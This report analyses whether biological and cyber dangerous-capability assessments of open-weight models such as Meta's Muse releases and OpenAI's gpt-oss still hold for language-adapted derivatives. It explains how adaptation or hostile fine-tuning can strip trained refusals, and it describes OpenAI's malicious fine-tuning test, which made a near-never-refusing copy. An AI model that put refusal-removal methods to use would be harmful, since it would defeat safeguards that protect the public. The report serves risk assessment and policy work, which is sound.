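# Whether dangerous-capability assessments of open-weight models cover their language-adapted derivatives

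## What a release assessment tests and what language adaptation changes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Before publishing the weights of a large model, developers such as Meta and OpenAI test whether it could give serious help with a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The release assessment consists of these tests and the developer's judgement of severe risk based on them. A model that another organisation makes by changing the published weights is a derivative of the original. Many derivatives are language-adapted models, which organisations in Japan, India, Southeast Asia and elsewhere retrain to work better in their own languages. The original developer's assessment may not still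 hold for the retrained model.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives as its example of what open weights permit retraining a model on a language missing from its original training text. It adds that the same access lets people remove a model's safeguards and share the result, and that a developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them.

### Where knowledge and refusals come from

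Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or decline them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that removing knowledge afterwards is difficult.

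The developer then does instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. When a request is harmful, the good answer is to decline, and this teaches the model to refuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use. But it safeguards only the model's behaviour, so a model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still hold the explanation in its weights.

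Organisations outside the United States and China have two reasons to adapt someone else's model. The strong open models work best in English, and adapting one may cost less than building a model from nothing. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) notes that about 90% of the documents used to pretrain Meta's Llama 2 were English, against roughly 40% in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Earlier studies reported that adaptation took far less training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP) than building from nothing. Takase and Honda dispute this for knowledge of Japanese culture, where scores rose with the logarithm of the compute spent on Japanese text, whether or not the developer had started from an existing model. The fit is loose (R² = 0.57) and covers models of up to 32 billion parameters. But on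 mathematics and general-knowledge questions translated into Japanese, scores followed the total compute spent across all languages. An adapting developer, meaning the organisation that makes the derivative, therefore still inherits general ability from the original developer's training.

Adaptation usually repeats both stages on a smaller scale. The adapting developer first continues pretraining, training the model to predict text in a large new corpus that is mostly in the target language, and then does its own instruction tuning. Developers generally try to preserve the original model's abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) reports that when the new corpus contains no English, the model soon loses much of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and its performance in the target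 language later suffers. *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025) describes mixing Italian with source-language text so that the adapted Mistral and Llama models keep their earlier performance. No step in this process specifically removes hazardous knowledge, so the adapted model presumably retains it along with its other knowledge.

A language-adapted model's refusals depend partly on which version of the original model its developer started from. Among the models that Takase and Honda compared, Qwen2.5-bakeneko-32B-Instruct started from the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whereas the Japanese companies ABEJA and ELYZA started from the instruction-tuned version. A developer that starts from the pretrained version has to train any refusals it wants, while one that starts from the instruction-tuned version inherits refusals but may weaken them unintentionally. Casper and colleagues cite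 several studies in which harmless fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) led to harmful behaviour.

### The steps of a release assessment

An assessment begins with a threat scenario, a statement of who might do what with the model's help. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a 32-billion-parameter programming model, uses four scenarios, including the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network and the spread of medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. The scenario also determines what the developer leaves untested. Meta did not test a maliciously retrained copy because it assumed the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models.

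The developer then tests the model's knowledge and its grasp of laboratory procedure. Three biology tests recur in the assessments of open-weight models:

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons knowledge, 1,273 of them on biology in the set that Meta used.
- VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks for practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong.
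- ProtocolQA presents a published laboratory protocol with an error introduced into it and asks which step needs correcting; *LABBench2* (2026), the paper on its successor, describes it as an early measure of this skill.

These scores are easier to interpret when they are low. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. High scores are now common. Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, the lowest of the four models Meta compared. On VCT it scored 23.8%, close to the human experts' 22%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the American start-up's first open-weight model, gives 52% on the text questions of a newer VCT edition, against 21.1% for experts. When a model outscores the experts, the developer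 needs other evidence that it would give a would-be attacker little help.

An uplift study is meant to supply it. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave each five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the comparison measured what Beam would add beyond a model already in circulation. A specialist marked the plans against a rubric. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and a single Kimi user with 56 points accounted for most of the difference. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the result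 was not statistically significant and that nobody had checked the plans in a laboratory. With so few people, the trial could have missed a real effect, and it had no group working without an AI model.

The developer then uses this evidence to assign a risk rating. Meta placed Code World Model within its "moderate" threshold because it performed at or below the level of other open models. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited", which in its scheme means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Both ratings are based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. NTIA endorses this approach but warns that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Meta and Reflection AI both published their weights.

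### Three ways a derivative can differ

Language adaptation can weaken the refusals that kept users from a model's hazardous knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. It can also add hazardous capabilities if the new corpus contains material the original model never learned. It can also make existing hazardous knowledge usable by people whose language the original model handled badly.

These changes can arrive together. Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B is a Japanese derivative of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Takase and Honda tested both on harmless subjects:

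| Test | Original | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Broad academic questions, in English | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| The same questions, in Japanese | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| JAQKET, questions on Japanese culture, in Japanese | 27.5 | 65.5 |

On the academic questions, the English score hardly changed while the Japanese score rose, as one would expect if the derivative had become better at using its existing knowledge in Japanese. The gain on JAQKET is too large for fluency alone to explain, and the obvious explanation is that the model learned new facts from the Japanese corpus. But without an English version of those questions, nobody can tell how many of the answers the original model could already have given in English. A higher score on a Japanese virology test could likewise reflect new knowledge, better use of existing knowledge, or both.

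Adaptation can also reduce a model's capability. On school mathematics in Japanese, Qwen2.5 scored 76.0 and ABEJA's derivative of it scored 32.8.

### Assessments that count on refusals

A pre-mitigation assessment tests what a model can do before the developer applies safety training and filters, so its result does not depend on refusals. A hostile fine-tuning test goes further, because the developer retrains its own model as a capable attacker might and then measures what it can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. A developer can instead test the finished model with its refusals in place and treat them as part of the reason it is safe.

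A single assessment can include some tests whose scores depend on refusals and others whose scores do not, and one has to read the scoring rules to tell which are which. In Reflection AI's VCT run, any response that did not exactly match the correct answer counted as wrong, so the score would not have distinguished a refusal from a lack of knowledge. For the chemistry part of WMDP, the company compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the four answer letters, which gave it no opportunity to refuse. On a third test, World-Class Biology, the treatment of refusals made only a small difference. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as failures and 39.8% with them excluded. But the company also cites refusal evidence for its overall biology rating, and on a test made up of requests that a model should decline, Beam declined 64.6%. An adaptation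 that weakened those refusals would remove one of the stated grounds for the rating but not the others.

Suppose a developer asks its model 100 questions about weapons-related biology, and has decided not to release any model that answers 60 or more correctly.

| Invented model | English, refusals removed | English, refusals in place | Japanese, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10 | 20 |
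| Derivative with weaker refusals | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Derivative with added capability | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Derivative with better Japanese | 50 | 10 | 45 |

If the developer tests with refusals removed, it records 50 and releases the model. An adaptation then weakens the refusals, and users get 45 answers instead of 10. The assessment still holds, because 45 is within the 50 already recorded. If the developer had tested only the finished model, it would have recorded 10, which would now be far too low. It would also have recorded 10 for a model able to answer 90, if the refusals were strict enough.

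Neither method accounts for added capability. Training on new data raises the derivative's score to 65, which is over the limit and could not have been predicted from the 50 or the 10. A pre-mitigation assessment offers at most a margin. If the original's capability is K and the limit is L, the release decision still holds when the added capability is less than L − K, which here is 10 points. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes the related point that auditors cannot assess the risks of modifying a model by testing its inputs and outputs.

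When the limit is set by what other open models can already do, a model's margin depends on how capable those models are. Code World Model was about 17 points behind gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model in Meta's VCT comparison. Beam was 4.4 points behind the leader on VCT and came first, with 61%, on a companion test about dangerous human pathogens. Neither company bases its rating on one test, but judging by these scores, a modest gain in virology would probably matter more for a derivative of Beam than for one of Code World Model.

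The derivative with better Japanese is harder to classify. Its score of 45 is below the 50 that the developer had already accepted in English, so no user gets more from it than an English speaker could get from the original, but more people can use it. The risk has changed little if the threat scenario concerns one skilled attacker who reads English, but it has grown if the scenario concerns how many unskilled people could obtain help. An assessor who tests only in English will not detect that increase.

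For any original model and its derivative, the main questions are what the release assessment covered, what the adaptation could have added, and who should assess the result. The last is the hardest to settle. The original developer publishes its assessment before the adapting developer has chosen a corpus. The adapting developer knows its corpus but may not have the tests. WMDP is public, but Meta lists VCT among the private ones. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. Neither developer can assume that a government will check the derivative. According to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), even the US administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

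## Meta's frameworks and its 2026 open-weight releases

Meta has a written rule for what happens to a model's risk rating after a modification. It has released two open-weight models since writing that rule, so one can compare the rule with Meta's practice. Meta began releasing open weights in February 2023 with the Llama family, from which the Japanese Swallow model is derived. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI ecosystem, but over the past year the company has mixed open releases with proprietary ones.

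Meta has used three frameworks in that time. It published the Frontier AI Framework 1.1 in February 2025 (Meta, 2025) and replaced it in April 2026 with version 2 of the same policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. By October the company was using the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, under which it assessed the model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

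### The 2025 framework

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta identified outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons, wrote threat scenarios for each, and assessed how much a model would help bring them about. A model that gave no significant uplift towards any scenario was rated "moderate", and Meta could release it. A model that gave significant uplift was rated "high", and Meta would not release it unless the risk was reduced to moderate. A model was rated "critical" if a scenario would not occur without it.

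For these tests, Meta prepared the model to reflect the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan a task, call other programs and act over many steps. Adding it does not change the model's weights, but language adaptation does. The body of the framework does not discuss retraining by other people. It mentions fine-tuning as one of Meta's own safety measures and in the definition of a full release, which can consist of pretrained or fine-tuned versions. Meta's promise to assess how a model's capabilities "might be enhanced" could cover retraining on a generous reading, but the examples that follow are tools, scaffolding and the automation of AI research.

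Because Meta tested for a particular attacker, it could also assume, as it did for Code World Model, that the attacker could not retrain a model. That may be reasonable for a lone criminal, but it overlooks well-meaning developers who adapt models and are good at retraining them. Such a developer could accidentally weaken a model's refusals and publish the derivative. An attacker could then download it instead of training one.

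Meta listed better monitoring of open models after release as a topic for future research. People run downloaded copies on their own computers, so Meta has no routine way to learn what changes they have made.

### What changed in version 2

Meta dates version 2 to 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, then a proprietary model.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
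|---|---|---|
| Test for a high rating | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Consequence of a high rating | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Enhancements that Meta tests for | Tools and scaffolding | Tools and scaffolding, plus further training if the weights will be open |
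| Modified models | No rule | Same rating if the change is "non-material" |

Version 2 is also clearer about which copy of the model a rating describes. Meta typically tests a copy without safety mitigations, and its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating from those results. Meta then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with mitigations in place.

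Meta considers a model with a "moderate or lower" rating safe for broad deployment even without specific safeguards against the listed scenarios, so that judgement still applies if a derivative loses the model's refusals. But Meta may release a model with a high rating only if safeguards have reduced the residual risk, and a derivative that loses those safeguards is high-risk again.

The same Indonesian or Hindi retraining run could therefore be harmless with one original model and a serious risk with another. To tell which, a developer adapting a model needs to know its pre-mitigation rating. A statement that the finished model met the conditions for release does not include that rating.

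### Tests for models with open weights

Meta adjusts its tests to the access that users will have. In cybersecurity, it assesses the base model for internal use, and adds scaffolding and tools to the tests for its own apps and for access through an API (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model). For open weights, it also assesses what the model can do after fine-tuning. Across all the risk areas, Meta promises to train the model in the hazardous domain before releasing its weights, to estimate the upper limit of its ability. This is effectively a hostile fine-tuning test, although Meta does not call it that, and it is similar to the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

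Such a test can change a model's rating in the first stage of the cybersecurity assessment. Meta gives the model simple hacking exercises and records how often it solves one within ten attempts. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, the model is rated "moderate or lower". If it is 75% or above in any category, the model is provisionally rated high and undergoes harder tests on realistic networks and software. Suppose a model reaches 70% as trained and 78% after fine-tuning on hacking tasks. Meta could offer it as a closed product with a moderate rating, but an open release would have to wait for the harder tests.

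A test of this kind should also leave some margin for language adaptation, because training aimed at virology ought to raise a virology score more than training on general Thai web pages does. But the estimate depends on the training data, and a developer adapting the model may have technical literature in its own language that Meta lacked. Version 2 also does not require testing in more than one language.

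The framework is harder to apply to safeguards. When Meta evaluates them for an open release, it promises to consider attackers who can continue training the model. Its worked example for biology, however, uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model declines requests that could support biological weapons development. Meta expects at least 80% refusals or safe responses, and at least 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could meet both thresholds and still lose its refusals when fine-tuned, unless the attacks include continued training. In that case, a high-risk open model would have to keep refusing after someone had trained it not to. Meta does not specify how much training the refusals must withstand.

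### The inheritance rule

Section 3.3.1 of version 2 contains the rule on modified models. Meta presumes that a model keeps its rating after a "non-material" modification, even one that increases a hazardous capability. Its examples are fine-tuning, scaffolding and the addition of tools. The modified model must keep safeguards at least equivalent to the original's. Meta requires a new preparedness report, its published risk assessment, only in the circumstances set out in section 2.2.1:

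- Meta releases a new frontier model that it has pretrained from scratch.
- Meta releases a significant update to one of its models, and the update either involves substantially more compute than the last version with a report or takes the model across a risk threshold.
- Meta releases one of its models with significant changes that "materially increase" hazardous capabilities, such as new tools or the ability to handle speech.
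- Meta considers a report appropriate for some other reason, such as a change in regulation.

In Section 2.2.2, Meta promises to update existing reports promptly when a change in circumstances, such as a major incident or a move from closed to open release, materially alters the earlier assessment.

The framework does not define "non-material". Its list of triggers uses the phrase "materially increase", which suggests that a modification is non-material if it adds little hazardous capability, but determining that requires measuring the modified model. Meta promises to monitor performance throughout development and to run further evaluations when certain indicators rise, so there may be some evidence to check the presumption against. But Meta does not specify a minimum test that a modified model must pass before it inherits a rating.

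Suppose Meta itself adapted Muse Spark Open to Indonesian by training it on 100 billion tokens of new text. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training would take about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Version 2 treats any model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, about 4,000 times as much, as frontier AI. If the original model's training compute was anywhere near that threshold, the adaptation would add a negligible amount, and the compute trigger would not apply.

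The capability trigger might apply, but Meta's examples of it do not include a new human language. The Indonesian model would most likely inherit the original's rating without a new report, unless Meta had noticed an improvement in hazardous skills. That could be the right outcome for most adaptations. Inheriting the rating is less safe when the original is just below a threshold, because a small gain would change the rating.

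Meta has at least once tested a modified model when it might have relied on the presumption. In Muse Spark Contemplating, several AI agents built on Muse Spark work together on a problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes evaluations in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and concludes that the new version "retains the same risk thresholds" as Muse Spark. Because the rating came from these evaluations, the case does not show how reliable the presumption would have been without them.

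### Whom the rules bind

These commitments concern Meta's own models. Meta defines frontier AI as a model "that we are developing for deployment", and the triggers for updated models refer to "our existing released models". A company in Jakarta that retrains Muse Spark Open has no duty under the framework to test the result, keep its refusals or tell Meta about it. The company also cannot rely on the inheritance rule for reassurance, because Meta wrote that rule for changes it makes itself, with its own staff watching the results and its own safeguards still in place. The European Union has a separate legal test for when an organisation that modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

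An outside derivative could still affect Meta's self-imposed obligations. If the Jakarta company's model showed that the original was more dangerous than Meta had believed, or played a part in a major incident, Meta would arguably have to update its report on the original under section 2.2.2, but it would first have to find out. Meta says that its incident programme draws on both external and internal sources, which might bring a serious case to its attention. However, its commitment to monitor malicious cyber use covers its own products. Version 1.1 listed better monitoring of "open source AI models" as future research, while version 2 refers just to "models".

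### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that the company promised the same day to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched with closed weights five days earlier. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, training the smaller model to reproduce behaviour of the larger one.

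The inheritance rule does not clearly cover distillation. Distillation produces a new set of weights, so Muse Glimmer is not a modified copy of Muse Spark as a fine-tuned model would be, although it gets some of its abilities from Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer is also far too small to count as frontier AI by training compute. By the same estimate as before, a model with 30 billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Under version 2 it would have to qualify through its abilities instead, either by being likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced models in a risk area, or by matching a model that Meta had already found capable of contributing to a catastrophe.

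Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card (information sheet) published with the weights, rates chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". If Meta rated the model before mitigations, as version 2 provides, the rating would still hold for a Vietnamese or Swahili derivative that lost its refusals. It might not hold for a derivative that also gained knowledge of virology, and the label alone does not show how close Muse Glimmer was to a high rating.

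Meta also states on the card that it trained the model on data from more than 100 languages. This makes an adaptation less likely to give an entirely new group of users access to the model's knowledge, since some of them could already use the original. But the number of training languages shows little about how well the model works in any one of them. Some of these languages could make up only a tiny share of the text, and their speakers would have the most to gain from an adapted version.

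A rating can also end up attached to a model that Meta never assessed. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a user called arpecious offers a model named *Optime 30B* with Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, including the line that credits Meta's laboratory as author. The card still applies if the weights are an unchanged copy, but if arpecious retrained the model, someone who downloads it could mistake Meta's assessment of Muse Glimmer for an assessment of Optime.

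### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training so that the model would remain safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services.

Those guardrails had been important to the earlier releases. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the residual risk of the first Muse Spark acceptable for deployment within the company's assistant, Meta AI, where Meta runs the model and can add filters. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, reports that the next version reached the high-risk threshold before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 because "multi-layered mitigations" had reduced the residual risk to moderate or lower in every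 area.

Version 2 mentions input and output filters, rate limits, identity checks and monitoring for abuse. These safeguards work while Meta runs the model, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out, and then only the refusals trained into the model remain. This explains why Meta gave the open version more safety training. It also raises the question of whether the model would have qualified for release without that training.

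Meta reports in its announcement that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It does not say there whether the rating depends on the added safety training, and it does not mention tests on retrained copies or give a pre-mitigation rating for Muse Spark 1.2, the direct predecessor. The company refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon. People could therefore download and retrain the weights before the full report was available.

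Meta could have justified the release in several ways, and each would have different consequences for a language-adapted model:

| Possible basis for the release | If adaptation weakens refusals | If adaptation adds hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk was moderate or lower even without refusals | The assessment still holds | It holds until the derivative crosses the threshold |
| Risk was high, and refusals reduced it | The assessment fails | The risk rises further if the refusals fail too |
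| Risk was high, and refusals survived Meta's retraining tests | It holds if the adaptation resembles the retraining that Meta tested | Refusals have to contain a more capable model |

Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk before mitigations in July, and version 1.2, launched a month later, is probably no less capable of causing harm. This makes the case in the first row of the table less likely but still possible. Meta may have set its thresholds differently in the newer framework, or removed hazardous knowledge from the model in addition to training it to refuse. Until the basis for the release is clear, a developer adapting the model would be prudent to assume that Meta released it partly because of its refusals, and to test whether the adapted model still has them.

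Meta also does not explain in the announcement what the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework changed. It describes the framework there only as covering "the most severe risks" and setting thresholds for release. How much of version 2 applies to the company's most capable open model depends on whether the new framework keeps the inheritance rule and still requires further training as part of the tests. Patience reports that in August Meta announced an independent board structure to govern model releases. Under version 2, the company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk made the final decision.

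Meta expects people to retrain Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software support supplied with the release for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Two desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them can run the model, but retraining it takes far more memory, so fewer organisations will be able to adapt it than Muse Glimmer. Those that can are likely to be well-funded companies and national projects, which should find it easier to pay for a new assessment.

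### What the licences ask of adapting developers

Because a licence binds the people who use a model, while a framework binds only the company that adopts it, Meta could have used its licences to require developers who adapt its models to test the derivatives. According to Riley, the new Muse Model License lets developers adapt Muse Spark Open and ship it in their own software without paying a fee. It requires their products to carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and prohibits using the model for military purposes or in critical infrastructure.

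The licence also requires a business with more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model as a service. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* adds that the business must notify Meta, that the threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies, and that developers may train custom variants or distil smaller models. No term in either account would require a developer adapting the model to repeat a biology test, preserve refusals or report what its new data contained.

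The label lets a user trace a product back to its original model. The revenue threshold brings some large companies into contact with Meta, which could ask about safety during negotiations. But both benefits are side effects of commercial terms. A university that adapted the model and gave the weights away would have no revenue to bring it to Meta's attention, and its derivative could spread more widely than a paid service.

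Muse Glimmer comes with fewer conditions. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* quotes Meta describing the model's licence, Apache 2.0, as permissive. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute a work if they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. It would not require arpecious, for instance, to find out whether its changes had made the model more dangerous.

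### The case for openness

In version 2, Meta argues that open weights help safety because they let the broader community inspect models and assess their capabilities independently, which should improve risk evaluation in general. This is an advantage for language adaptation. Researchers in Tokyo can, without Meta's permission, test Muse Spark Open in Japanese, compare it with a Japanese derivative and examine how the weights differ. With a closed model, they can study only what the provider lets them access.

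This argument has two weaknesses. These checks come after the release, when Meta can no longer withdraw the weights, and outsiders may not have the private biology tests. Outside scrutiny is useful alongside a pre-release assessment but does not adequately replace it.

Meta's reasoning also includes a comparison with models already available. It evaluates each frontier model alongside a selected group of comparable models, both its own and other companies'. Riley reports from Meta's own results that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, behind the Chinese open model Kimi K3 at 85. On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can find and use the right software tools, it scored 89.2 and beat every rival that Meta listed. Neither test measures hazardous ability directly, but an attacker who wanted help with code could already find a stronger open model, while one who wanted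 a model to carry out a long task with many tools might gain something from Meta's.

Version 2 makes this argument harder for Meta to use. Both frameworks cover only "net new" outcomes. In version 1.1 that meant outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools and resources, so an outcome could have dropped out of the framework once another company's model made it possible. Version 2 instead compares with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so rival models no longer affect which outcomes Meta has to consider. They still affect how it measures a model's contribution, because Meta's definition of an uplift study gives the control group existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. If each new release became available to the control group, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single model showing much uplift.

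Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the broader political argument that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* summarises it. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the long essay he published in August as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop proprietary models. Countries whose languages those companies serve poorly benefit considerably from being able to adapt a strong model without asking permission, and requiring Meta's approval for every derivative would remove much of that benefit.

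Some commentators doubt Meta's motive. Patience sees the policy as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control, and Thurrott's reviewer suspects that Meta adopted it because its AI strategy is faltering. The motive matters little for safety, since a release can be safe or dangerous whatever the reason for it. The safety objection is that Meta benefits from wide adaptation of its models, including through influence over what others build, while its commitments to test and to maintain safeguards cover only its own models.

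Meta's case for openness does not cover all its models. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

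## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning

OpenAI has already run and published the kind of test that Meta promises in version 2 of its framework. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, as open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Before the release, it retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the result with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had instead estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

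### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong machine learning knowledge, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could extensively train an existing model like gpt-oss but could not build one from scratch.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement-learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models. It made one version that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. It trained a second version for biology, using specialist tasks and teaching it to browse the web more effectively, and a third for cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. It did not release any of them. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk area it tracks, because it judged the model far from dangerous there and did not expect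 fine-tuning to change that.

The relevant threshold was "High", the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. It also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

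### The scores

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the models with human experts on several biology tests. Four of them also appear in the paper:

| Test | Task | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Answer questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Pick answers that few people outside the field know | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus of experts) | Between the two |
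| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find and fix an error in a published laboratory protocol | 42% (median); 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, whereas the retrained version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a browser. Even after training aimed at protocol errors, the model was worse than the experts at correcting them.

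In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model did worse than o3 on everything except tacit knowledge, where it was one point ahead. In the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too. But the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped to run four more tests, and on average the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The claim that gpt-oss stays below o3 in biology is therefore weaker than it appears from OpenAI's own tests.

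Retraining made little difference to the model's cybersecurity performance. OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level exercises, the retrained model improved slightly, but within the margin of error, and finished 3 percentage points behind o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed came from trouble with long tasks, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

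OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss.

That comparison was uneven because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. It used prompts designed to get round their refusals, but their worst-case abilities are probably higher than the reported scores. The unevenness makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it is, so it does not weaken the case for the release. But it also means the test provides no worst-case estimate for a Hindi or Thai model built on Qwen or DeepSeek.

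### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed a draft of the method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered urgent. It added training data on faulty protocols, created TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers were not online, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

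OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little benefit from extending it to the others. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to calculate what an attacker could achieve by combining open and closed models, using the closed model wherever it did not refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless substitute questions in its tests, so the calculation would show little about malicious tasks. This is reasonable, but it also shows a limit of the tests, most of which measure skills related to weapons work rather than the work itself.

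METR (2025) published its own account of the review. OpenAI had asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but reports that its conclusions did not change.

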